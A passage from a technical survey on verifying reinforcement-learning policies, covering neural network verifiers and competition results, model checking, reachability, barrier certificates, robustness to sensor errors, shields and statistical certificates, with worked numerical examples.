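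Typical networks can still be tractable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest whose tasks include 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers classified all 100 networks correctly.

### Bounds and splitting in a small case

Faster methods compute bounds on the output and look at separate cases only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose the accurate reading is 0.6 and the sensor may err by 0.2, so the reading x lies in [0.4, 0.8]. The safe action's score exceeds that of the alternative by

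lead(x) = 0.1 + max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The policy keeps choosing the safe action as long as the lead is positive.

Interval bounds treat each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, so the lead is at least 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the lead is always positive. The bound combines the first unit's output at x = 0.4 with the second's at x = 0.8, but x cannot have both values at once.

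The verifier can split the problem according to whether the second unit is active. For x up to 0.5 it is inactive, and the lead is x − 0.2, with a minimum of 0.2 at x = 0.4. For larger x it is active, the two x terms cancel, and the lead is exactly 0.3. The lead is positive in both cases, so the action is stable for every reading in the region. Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure on large networks, splitting again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. If all the computed outputs for some part of the region are forbidden, every input in that part is a violation.

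A linear relaxation often needs fewer splits because it keeps track of x. It encloses each uncertain unit between two straight lines. On [0.4, 0.8], the second unit never exceeds the line 0.75x − 0.3, which joins its values at the two ends. The first unit is always active and equals x − 0.3. The lead is therefore at least

0.1 + (x − 0.3) − (0.75x − 0.3) = 0.1 + 0.25x,

which is never below 0.2. This proves the property without any split.

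With a less accurate sensor, the relaxation alone is no longer enough. If x can be anywhere in [0, 0.8], both units are uncertain. The upper line for the second unit becomes 0.375x, and the lower line for the first can be α(x − 0.3) with any slope α between 0 and 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a minimum lead of −0.2. The best slope, 0.375, gives −0.0125, which is just below zero and still inconclusive. Splitting the range once at x = 0.5 then shows that the lead is at least 0.1 when x is below 0.5 and exactly 0.3 when x is above it.

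The verifier α,β-CROWN applies these ideas on graphics processors, so it can bound many parts of a problem at once. The α in its name refers to the slopes, which it improves by gradient ascent, and the β refers to multipliers that use each split to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer program.

### Counting and mapping the violations

A single counterexample shows little about how serious a failure is. Suppose further training lowers the lead in the small case by 0.25 everywhere. On [0.4, 0.8], the lead is then x − 0.45 for readings up to 0.5 and 0.05 for higher ones. A solver would report a violation and perhaps return the reading 0.41. A full map would show that the policy fails for readings up to 0.45, the lowest eighth of the region. If all readings in the region are equally likely and the wrong action loses 2 units of return, the expected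 loss is 0.25 per visit. The designer can calculate this loss from the map but not from the counterexample. The map also shows where to collect more training data or where a backup controller should take over.

Finding every violation is harder than finding one. In a network built from a 3-SAT formula, each solution of the formula is a violating input, so counting the violations means counting the solutions, which can be difficult even when a single solution is easy to find. Counting violations is therefore #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

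Marzari and colleagues compare exact mapping with three faster methods. PREMAP uses bounds to find regions that contain only violations, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely partly on sampling and may include a few harmless inputs. The tasks include VCAS, a system for avoiding collisions by climbing or descending, a simulated moon landing, and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft rejoins a formation:

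| Task | Method | Share of violations covered | Error | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
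| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

On VCAS, PREMAP was about 500 times faster than exact mapping and ε-ProVe nearly 10,000 times faster, but both missed more than 9% of the violations. On LunarLander, they missed about a quarter. These maps may be good enough for estimating how often a policy fails, but a safety system that overrides the policy only inside the mapped region needs a map that contains every violation, even if it also includes some harmless inputs. Overriding the policy on those inputs can reduce the nominal return.

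### A parking agent checked with Marabou

A proof covers only the region of inputs that the designer supplies, and that region can be too small to be useful. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a policy that reads 61 lidar distances and some signals from the car, and controls throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. They took three risky moments from successful simulated runs and defined two forbidden outputs for each, such as strong acceleration while steering hard to one side between two parked cars. The solver Marabou returned "unsat" for all six, meaning that no input in the regions it checked produces the forbidden output.

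Each region, however, was a single recorded input, so running the network once on that input would have given the same answer without a solver. To study noise, Bellotti and colleagues added random errors to the lidar signal 1,000 times per test and checked each noisy input separately. In one setting, 11% of the noisy inputs led to a forbidden output. To prove robustness to noise rather than test it, the region would have to contain every lidar reading within some margin of the recorded one, which Bellotti and colleagues leave to future work.

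The forbidden outputs also have a gap. In the scenario with a car behind, one check forbids reversing at a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other forbids reversing at 0.75 or more. A policy that reversed at 0.6 would pass both.

Under heavy noise the car often stood still and so avoided the forbidden outputs. Bellotti and colleagues point out that the system could then ask the driver to take over. But a policy that never moved the car would pass all six checks at every noise level, so the designer also needs a requirement that the car moves when it is safe.

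### Training on counterexamples

Solvers sometimes find failures that a good average score hides. Marzari's thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a robot that generally reached its target using only lidar. Verification found an input at which the robot got stuck, alternating between actions forever. Placing an extra obstacle nearby changed the lidar reading enough for the robot to escape and reach the target.

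In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) use such counterexamples during training to correct the network whenever the verifier finds an unsafe action. They tested this on Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Success rates rose substantially, and training took up to 70% fewer episodes.

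The number of episodes excludes the verifier's running time, so the saving in total computation may be smaller. The standard versions of Frozen Lake have only 16 or 64 cells, so a program could check all of them by running the policy once in each. Counterexamples should be more valuable for policies with continuous sensors, where nobody can list every input. Correcting one mistake can cause another, so the designer has to verify the final policy again, as Bastani and colleagues did after repairing their tree.

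### ACAS Xu and the size of policy within reach

The standard test for verifiers is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes as input five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property that verifiers check is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

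Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 claims to check. In the original experiments, the solver took from seconds to days per claim and never finished some of them. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of just under two minutes per claim, three verifiers settled all 186. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample means one bad advisory, which a later advisory might still correct.

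α,β-CROWN won the competition, as it had the year before according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third.

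These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
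| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

Verifiers can therefore usually answer questions about a single decision when the policy takes a few dozen sensor readings as input and has up to a few hundred thousand parameters. For camera images and networks with millions of parameters, they settle most questions about small pixel changes but leave many open. The number of parameters alone doesn't predict difficulty well. For example, in some of the VGGNet-16 questions only one pixel can vary, so few units can switch between active and inactive.

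In the taxiing benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft using camera images. A second network, placed in front of the controller, generates each image from four numbers, so the verifier has to search only four dimensions instead of thousands. Two of the numbers describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two describe variations in the surroundings. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not apply to glare or a dirty lens.

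Verifier timeouts can distort comparisons between networks. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255. The smaller one classified 83.54% of undisturbed images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 66.04%. For the wider one, the figures were 85.37% and 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the smaller network and 14.33% for the wider one, so the true share of robust classifications is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the smaller network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network may therefore be better on both measures, despite the apparent trade-off between nominal performance and robustness.

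The competition's new format for properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express properties that involve more than one network. A designer could use it to check whether a robust policy ever chooses a different action from the original policy when the sensors are accurate. If the solver returns "unsat" for a region that contains every state the original policy can reach, the change has no nominal loss. If the solver finds a counterexample, an engineer can examine the situation in which the policies differ and decide whether the new action is justified.

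### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. They have no comparable check for a reported proof, which earns full points unless another verifier finds a counterexample. One verifier, SobolBox, reports some properties as proved after a sample-based search, and its developer describes these results as unsound. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so it is unclear from the score whether ACT is better at such networks or sometimes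 wrong. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds after every operation. If the safe action leads by only 0.000001, rounding can put another action ahead. The competition does not penalise a counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by up to 0.0001, but since 2026 such a counterexample no longer counts as refuting another verifier's proof. A designer can avoid most of these problems by requiring a lead of at least, say, 0.001 instead of any lead above zero. The action in the small case would pass, with a minimum lead of 0.2.

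## Model checking and reachability for whole trajectories

A robot makes thousands of decisions an hour, so even a small chance of failure in each one adds up. If each step fails independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 steps.

Individually harmless errors can also accumulate. Suppose a solver has proved that sensor noise never shifts a delivery robot sideways by more than 5 cm in one step. If the policy corrects half of any deviation at each step, the robot never strays more than 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 cm. If it corrects only 1%, the deviation can approach 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 cm, which is enough to hit the wall of a corridor two metres wide. Before hitting the wall, the robot may pass through positions where nobody has checked the policy's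 decisions.

A closed-loop proof therefore has to include the environment. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the classical approach, model checking, as exploring every possible behavior of a discrete model. Model checking either proves that the requirement always holds or finds a trajectory that violates it.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

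An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once the designer fixes a policy, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. For a policy without memory, these are

P_π(x′ | x) = Σ_u π(x, u) P(x′ | x, u).

Suppose the delivery robot is either in the centre of a corridor or at its edge. From the centre, it reaches the goal in the next step with probability 0.10, drifts to the edge with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in the centre. At the edge, it steers back to the centre if its sensor detects the edge. The sensor fails to detect it one time in ten, and the robot then collides with the wall. The owner requires the robot to reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99.

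Let c and e be the probabilities of success from the centre and from the edge. They satisfy

c = 0.10 + 0.01e + 0.89c

e = 0.9c

and the solution is c = 1/1.01, or about 0.9901. The policy just meets the requirement. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like these for much larger chains. The answer takes every possible trajectory into account, including rare ones that a simulation might never sample.

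Requirements can be more complicated than reaching a goal safely. Designers write them in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. A program translates the formula into an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula the robot has fulfilled, then combines the automaton with the model. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, according to Marzari and colleagues.

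### Intervals on the probabilities

The owner of the robot is unlikely to know that the probability of drifting is exactly 0.01. If it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.02, the designer can use this interval in the chain and compute the worst-case probability of success. This computation is the same as evaluating a fixed policy in a robust MDP.

Suilen and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm for intervals. At each step, it sorts the possible next states from worst to best, gives each state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst state. In the corridor, the edge is worse than the centre, so the worst case is a drift probability of 0.02. The probability of success falls to 1/1.02, or about 0.980, and the policy no longer meets the requirement.

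If the drift probability is d and the sensor misses the edge with probability q, the probability of success is 1/(1 + 10dq). A sensor that misses the edge only 5% of the time would therefore make up for the doubled drift.

These models usually include the assumption that an impossible transition stays impossible. If the designer's model has no direct transition from the centre to a collision, no choice of probabilities within the intervals can add one.

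### Neural networks as policies

To build the chain for a neural network, a program can start in the initial state, run the network there, add every state the chosen actions might lead to, and repeat this for the new states. The tool COOL-MC automates this construction and passes the chain to Storm. The program only needs the network's action probabilities, so this works for any internal network structure. The work grows with the number of reachable states, and ten sensors with ten possible readings each already allow 10 billion combinations.

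In principle, this also works for a language model that chooses actions from a written description of the current state, but it takes one query per reachable state. If the prompt also contains the earlier conversation, each history counts as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. For methods that analyse the network itself, Marzari and colleagues list Transformers, the architecture of most language models, as an open problem, because the attention mechanism does not fit the piecewise-linear form that many verifiers assume.

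For continuous states, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed a method that divides the state space into regions and treats each region as one state of an abstract model. One region might contain all positions within 20 cm of a wall, for example. If the chance of a collision is 2% at some of these positions and 15% at others, the abstract model uses the interval from 2% to 15%. When every interval contains the true probabilities for all states in its region, a worst-case guarantee for the abstract model also holds for the original one. Large regions keep the abstract model small but widen the intervals, so a safe policy may fail the check until the method splits some regions.

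### Reachable sets

If the designer knows the limits of a disturbance but not its probabilities, the program can compute which states the system might reach. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the network's actions over that set, and uses the dynamics to find a larger set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the steps covered.

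The sets tend to grow too large because each one includes states that the system cannot reach, and the next set then includes the successors of those states. Suppose a robot is x metres off course and its next deviation is x + u, where the policy chooses the correction u = −0.5x. The real deviation halves at every step. A program that keeps only separate ranges for x and u starts with x between −1 and 1, computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and adds the two to get a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next deviation. After ten steps its bound is almost 58 m, while the real deviation is at most 1 mm.

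The remedy is to track how u depends on x, as linear relaxations do for single decisions. If the program can prove that u is within 0.1 of −0.5x, a bound of r on the deviation becomes 0.5r + 0.1 after one step, and over many steps the bound approaches 0.2 m. If the policy corrects only 1% of the deviation per step, the same relaxation error produces a bound that rises towards 10 m, although the real deviation still shrinks. The rate at which the bounds loosen therefore depends on both the quality of the relaxation and how strongly the policy corrects deviations.

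The same calculation can include sensor errors. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the correction changes by at most 0.05 m, which the program adds to the bound at every step. For the policy that halves the deviation, the final bound rises from 0.2 m to 0.3 m.

Marzari and colleagues report that the bounds from one such method, by Everett and others, become more conservative as the number of steps grows. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but dividing each of six state variables into ten pieces produces a million sets. Researchers also lack standard benchmarks for whole trajectories, so they cannot rank these methods the way the annual competition ranks verifiers for single decisions.

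### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier function avoids the growing sets by replacing the trajectory with a condition on one step. The designer looks for a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − c) h(x)

for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every possible next state x′, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If h is at least zero at the start, it is at least zero after one step, and by the same argument after any number of steps. The system therefore never becomes unsafe.

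Suppose the robot that halves its deviation must stay within 1 m of its course, and the sensor error adds up to 0.05 m per step. The function h(x) = 1 − |x| is a valid barrier, because

h(x′) ≥ 1 − 0.5|x| − 0.05 = 0.45 + 0.5h(x),

which satisfies the condition with c = 0.5. This proves safety for an unlimited time.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system approaches its target by decreasing at every step outside the target region. In the example, |x| works for any deviation above 0.1 m, because the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.05, which is then smaller than |x|. The robot therefore returns to within about 0.1 m of its course.

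Such a function is hard to find. For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function, then use a solver to prove that it satisfies the condition. α,β-CROWN settled all the questions about such certificates in the verification competition, but those networks had only two to six inputs. The condition refers to every possible next state, so the proof depends on a correct model of the dynamics and a correct limit on the disturbance. If the sensor error in the example could add 0.6 m per step instead of 0.05 m, a robot at the 1 m limit could be 1.1 m off course after the next step.

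### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

These methods start with a given disturbance. A designer may instead know how much performance loss is acceptable and want to know how far the sensor can degrade before the loss exceeds that limit. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the policy receives observations instead of the true state.

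Their policies are finite-state controllers, not neural networks. Such a controller has a finite number of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, and the next observation determines which node follows. A deterministic policy without memory also fits this form if it has finitely many observations, with one node for each. A neural network with continuous inputs would fit only if the designer first rounded the inputs to finitely many values.

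The nominal sensor model Z₀ gives the probability of each observation for every action and resulting state. It is a noise kernel that may also depend on the last action. A deviation of size δ allows each of these probabilities to change by up to δ, as long as they still add up to 1 and no impossible observation becomes possible. Kraske and colleagues look for the largest δ such that

V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ

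for every permitted sensor model Z′, where V is the policy's value and Δ the largest acceptable loss. The left side is like robustness regret, but the baseline is the nominal sensor instead of a perfect one. A κ-robustness requirement fixes the noise and limits the loss, whereas this method fixes the loss and computes how much noise is acceptable.

The computation relies on the worst-case value never rising as δ grows. This holds because a larger δ permits every sensor model that a smaller δ permits, and usually more. So if a deviation of 0.2 is acceptable, every smaller deviation is too.

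This makes bisection possible. The program keeps a lower limit that has passed the check and an upper limit that has failed it, tests the midpoint and replaces one of the limits. After 24 halvings it knows the answer to within 10⁻⁷. It returns the lower limit, so any remaining error is on the safe side, provided that the program computes the worst-case values exactly. (The implementations approximate these values very closely.)

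In the corridor example, let the drift probability be 0.01 again, and suppose the owner accepts a success probability of 0.98. The sensor nominally misses the edge 10% of the time. A deviation of 0.5 lowers the success probability to 0.943, which is too low, and deviations of 0.25 and 0.125 also fail. A deviation of 0.0625 passes, with a success probability of 0.984. The search ends at a deviation of about 0.104, so the sensor may miss the edge up to about 20.4% of the time.

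### Fixed and history-dependent errors

Sensor errors can follow a fixed pattern or change depending on what happened before. Kraske and colleagues call the first case "sticky" because the adversary must choose one sensor model and keep it. In the second case, the adversary may choose different error probabilities for the same state and action after different histories.

Their example is a rover that can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer route around it. The sand is passable if it is either large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular. The rover first measures the grain size and then the texture, each with 99% accuracy. Passing through the corridor earns 1, taking the long route earns 0.9 and getting stuck earns 0.

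Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover should take the long route. It does so if both measurements are right, but also if both are wrong, because small-grained and smooth sand is impassable too. When a deviation of 0.1 lowers the accuracy to 89%, a fixed sensor model therefore leads to the correct decision with probability

0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.804.

An adversary that knows the history can prevent the lucky cases. After a wrong size measurement, it makes the texture measurement almost always right, which leads the rover into the sand. The probability of a correct decision is then

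0.89² + 0.11 × 0.01 ≈ 0.793,

where 0.01 is the smallest probability the experimenters allowed for a possible observation. Averaged over all four types of sand, the worst-case value is 0.852 with fixed errors and 0.847 with history-dependent ones. If the owner accepts a loss of 10%, the policy tolerates a deviation of 0.108 in the first case and 0.101 in the second.

The tolerance for history-dependent errors is never larger than the tolerance for fixed errors, because the adversary can always ignore the history. It is therefore a safe estimate for both cases, and it is much easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that the adversary needs to know only the controller's current node, not the whole history, because the node and the true state determine everything that can happen next. The program can then find the worst error separately for each node and state, in time polynomial in the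 size of the model.

With fixed errors, one choice affects several nodes, and a change that lowers the value at one node may raise it at another. Computation time can then grow exponentially with the number of uncertain probabilities, and no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. Non-rectangular uncertainty sets make robust MDPs difficult for the same reason. Suilen and colleagues report that when the policy can see the true state and the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, the optimal worst-case value is the same whether or not the adversary has to keep its choice.

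With separate choices, putting intervals directly on the combined probability of the next state and the next node would let the adversary change the robot's movements as well as its sensor readings. Kraske and colleagues therefore split each step into a movement step with fixed probabilities and an observation step with probability intervals.

### Scale and case studies

Kraske and colleagues tested both versions on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover examines rocks with an imperfect sensor, for an acceptable loss of 10%:

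| Grid | States | Time, history-dependent errors | Time, fixed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 801 | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 6 × 6 | 2,305 | 8 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 8 × 8 | 16,385 | 31 minutes | not reported |

The comparison favours the version for fixed errors because it covered only 35 steps, while the other covered an unlimited number. Its times also leave out part of the program's work. The Markov chain for the 8 × 8 grid had about 1.5 million states. The main obstacle with fixed errors was the number of uncertain probabilities that affect the result. RockSample has only two, but the program ran out of memory on a different problem with ten.

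The tolerances vary widely between problems. In the Tiger problem, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, a deviation of 0.003 can reduce the value by 5%. On the 5 × 5 RockSample grid, the same loss requires a deviation of 0.14. The worst permitted sensor reduces the value on this grid by only 35%, so any permitted sensor is acceptable to an owner who accepts a loss of 45%.

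In a larger version of the rover example, with full grid navigation, the owner accepts a 20% loss in value and the program returns a tolerance of 0.2. Kraske and colleagues then simulated the worst permitted sensor 10,000 times. On passable sand, the rover took the long route more often but still arrived. On impassable sand, it entered the corridor more often and got stuck. The same sensor errors therefore did little harm on passable sand and a lot on impassable sand, as in the two-state example.

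A second case study compares two policies for inspecting parts, one that relies on a measuring machine with 99% accuracy and one designed for a machine with about 90% accuracy. With its own machine, each policy lets through roughly one defective part in a hundred. The second policy tolerates much more measurement error before too many defective parts get through, a difference that does not show in the nominal error rates.

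The rule that impossible observations stay impossible can make the answer misleading. If the designer models a sensor as perfect, every wrong reading has zero probability, so only the perfect sensor model is permitted. The program would then report that the policy tolerates every deviation, even if it is fragile. To avoid this, the designer has to give each plausible error a small positive probability. A policy that ignores its sensor also gets the maximum tolerance, so policies should be compared using the same minimum value instead of the same loss.

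### Searching for failures

An exact calculation is usually infeasible for a simulated car with a neural policy, but a program can still search for deviations that make the car fail. *RL Robustness Analysis* describes a 2024 project that uses stochastic optimisation to vary steering, friction and sensor noise in autonomous driving, and that found failures standard evaluations had missed.

Such a search can put an upper bound on the error rate the policy tolerates, but a lower bound requires a proof, even if the search finds no failure. If a search finds that the corridor robot fails its requirement when the sensor misses the edge 25% of the time, and a proof covers rates up to 20%, the limit lies between 20% and 25%.

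*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines model checking with simulation. Its program groups similar states from recorded trajectories into a graph, which the model checker Storm checks against a safety requirement. The program then starts simulations from states with a high estimated risk and steers them towards situations that are rare in the recordings.

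Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each of three tasks. The search, limited to 100 episodes per task, found 94 in a maze task and 86 in a navigation task. After Le and colleagues added a safety mechanism that replaced risky actions, Storm found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 and 57.

The graph passing the check did not make the policy safe. Unlike an abstraction with guaranteed intervals, this graph contains only transitions that occurred in the recordings, and it often misrepresents the policy. It preserved the policy's action in about 83% of the groups of states in the navigation task, 51% in the maze, and 37% in a third task, insulin dosing.

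The search may also report violations that would not occur in practice. The program counts a violation when a learned estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold, which need not mean that the robot would collide. It also alters states directly, so it may produce states that no real trajectory reaches. Le and colleagues prove that their combined method is unlikely to miss a violation, but they assume that every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a group that the program has marked as risky. If the recordings are incomplete, the designer does not know whether this assumption holds.

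### When the model is wrong

A proof about a trajectory covers only the modelled environment, and the real robot may behave differently. Uncertainty sets partly address this by extending the proof to every environment in the set, and an engineer can compare a computed tolerance with measurements of the real sensor. But the sets cover only the kinds of error the designer thought of. For example, a proof that allows for a wrong friction coefficient does not cover a loose wheel. With very large sets, hardly any useful policy would pass verification.

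Guaranteed abstractions address a different part of the objection. They ensure that whatever the program proves about a simplified model also holds for the detailed model behind it, but the detailed model may still be inaccurate.

Engineers can also monitor the policy while it runs. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces any that would violate the requirement. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why a shield can be useful even for policies that seem safe. They selected the five best of more than 250 policies trained to navigate among obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs that led to an unsafe action. In a further test without a shield, the policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these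 are rates per trial, each policy was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision.

The shield prevented all collisions in the test and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made the computation 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues therefore propose verifying the policy in advance and running the shield only where the proof fails. ε-ProVe divides the inputs into probably safe and unsafe regions, and Marabou then checks the probably safe ones. In regions that pass, the robot can use the policy's action directly. However, a shield has its own model of which actions are safe, so using one still depends on a correct model.

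### Filtering actions or observations

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two ways of protecting a policy while it runs. The policy controls the speed of delivery drones on crossing routes, with about 65 drones per simulation. It relies on satellite positioning, which buildings or attackers can disrupt. At the highest level of disruption, positions can be wrong by up to 60 m along each axis and speeds by up to 2 m/s. Zongo and Wei count a near collision whenever two drones come within 100 m of each other.

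Both filters first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the received signals. The action filter uses a barrier function to check whether the policy's action would be safe in that situation, and replaces the action if not. The observation filter gives the policy that situation as input, as if it were real, and does not change the resulting action.

The action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter, set for errors of up to 70% of the maximum, reduced near collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulation. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, while the barrier condition covers only the next one, so replacing an action can disrupt a sequence that would have worked.

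They add that the action filter has a formal guarantee, which the observation filter lacks, and that this may matter for certification. But near collisions were about as frequent with the action filter as without it, so the guarantee evidently did not ensure separation in the simulations. This may be because the filter predicts the effect of a drone's own speed change but assumes that all other drones keep their speed. As with any barrier certificate, the guarantee depends on the model of the dynamics.

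The observation filter also made the drones less safe when the signals were accurate. Near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per simulation because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist. The filter reduced near collisions from 0.19 to 0.02 at a quarter of the maximum disruption, and from 0.67 to 0.08 at the maximum. If every flight had either accurate signals or a quarter of the maximum disruption, the filter would reduce total near collisions only if more than about 26% of flights were disrupted. If the disrupted flights were all at the maximum level, the threshold would be about 9%. Zongo and Wei did not measure how much the more cautious flying delays deliveries, so the total loss in performance with accurate signals may be larger than the rise in near collisions suggests.

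## Statistical certificates from sampling and added noise

When a policy or its environment is too complex for a proof, a designer can run the policy many times and use the results to make precise claims, though each holds only with a stated confidence. The simplest claims cover only the conditions of those runs. If the designer adds noise to the policy's observations, the claims can also cover every disturbance up to a certain size.

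### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction q of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.001, this chance falls to 5% at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

After 2,995 runs without a failure, the designer can claim a failure rate of at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, meaning that a policy with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular policy is safe, because that probability also depends on how common safe policies were to begin with.

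A test with no failures needs roughly 3/q runs to support a limit of q on the failure probability, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million runs. For a limit of one in a thousand, allowing one failure in the test raises the number of runs from 2,995 to 4,742, and the designer has to decide whether to allow it before starting.

In the study by Corsi and colleagues, each navigation policy completed 100 trials without a collision. This result supports a collision rate of at most 3%, which is consistent with the lower rates they measured later. Choosing among many policies weakens such evidence. If an engineer tests 250 policies that each collide in 3% of runs, about 12 of them will complete 100 trials without a collision by luck, so the engineer has to test the chosen policy again with new runs.

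The claim also fails if the environment changes. The corridor robot from the previous section collides on a share 10dq/(1 + 10dq) of its trips, where d is the probability of drifting to the edge and q is now the probability that the sensor misses the edge. With d = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the share is just under 0.1%. If a wet floor raises d to 0.05, the share rises to 4.8%, which no number of runs on the dry floor would have revealed.

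An adversary can do even more damage. Suppose the small regions where the policy chooses wrong actions in the earlier Q-learning example covered only a millionth of all readings. A test with 2,995 random readings would miss every such region with probability 99.7%, but an attacker could still reach one at every step.

### Environments with unknown parameters

Samples can also supply the probability intervals that a model checker needs. Suppose the corridor robot drifts to the edge 10 times in 1,000 steps from the centre. An exact binomial calculation gives a drift probability of at most 0.017 with 95% confidence. If the sensor misses the edge 10% of the time, the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.983. This bound meets a requirement of 0.98 but not one of 0.99. If several probabilities are unknown, the designer has to divide the 5% chance of error among them.

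Parameters such as payload or friction may vary between deliveries. The designer can draw 2,995 environments at random, for example from records of past deliveries, and compute the policy's return in each. With 95% confidence, at most one new environment in 1,000 will give a lower return than the worst in the sample. The calculation does not limit how much lower that return could be, and it assumes that future deliveries resemble the recorded ones.

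A designer who also uses the samples to choose the policy needs more of them. For convex problems, the scenario approach, a method from robust optimisation, gives the number required, which is 4,742 with two adjustable variables and about 15,700 with ten. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and a network has thousands of adjustable weights, so it is simpler to certify the policy on new environments after training.

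### Adding noise to a single decision

Randomised smoothing, first developed for image classifiers, protects a decision against every small disturbance. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that the policy chooses for the most copies.

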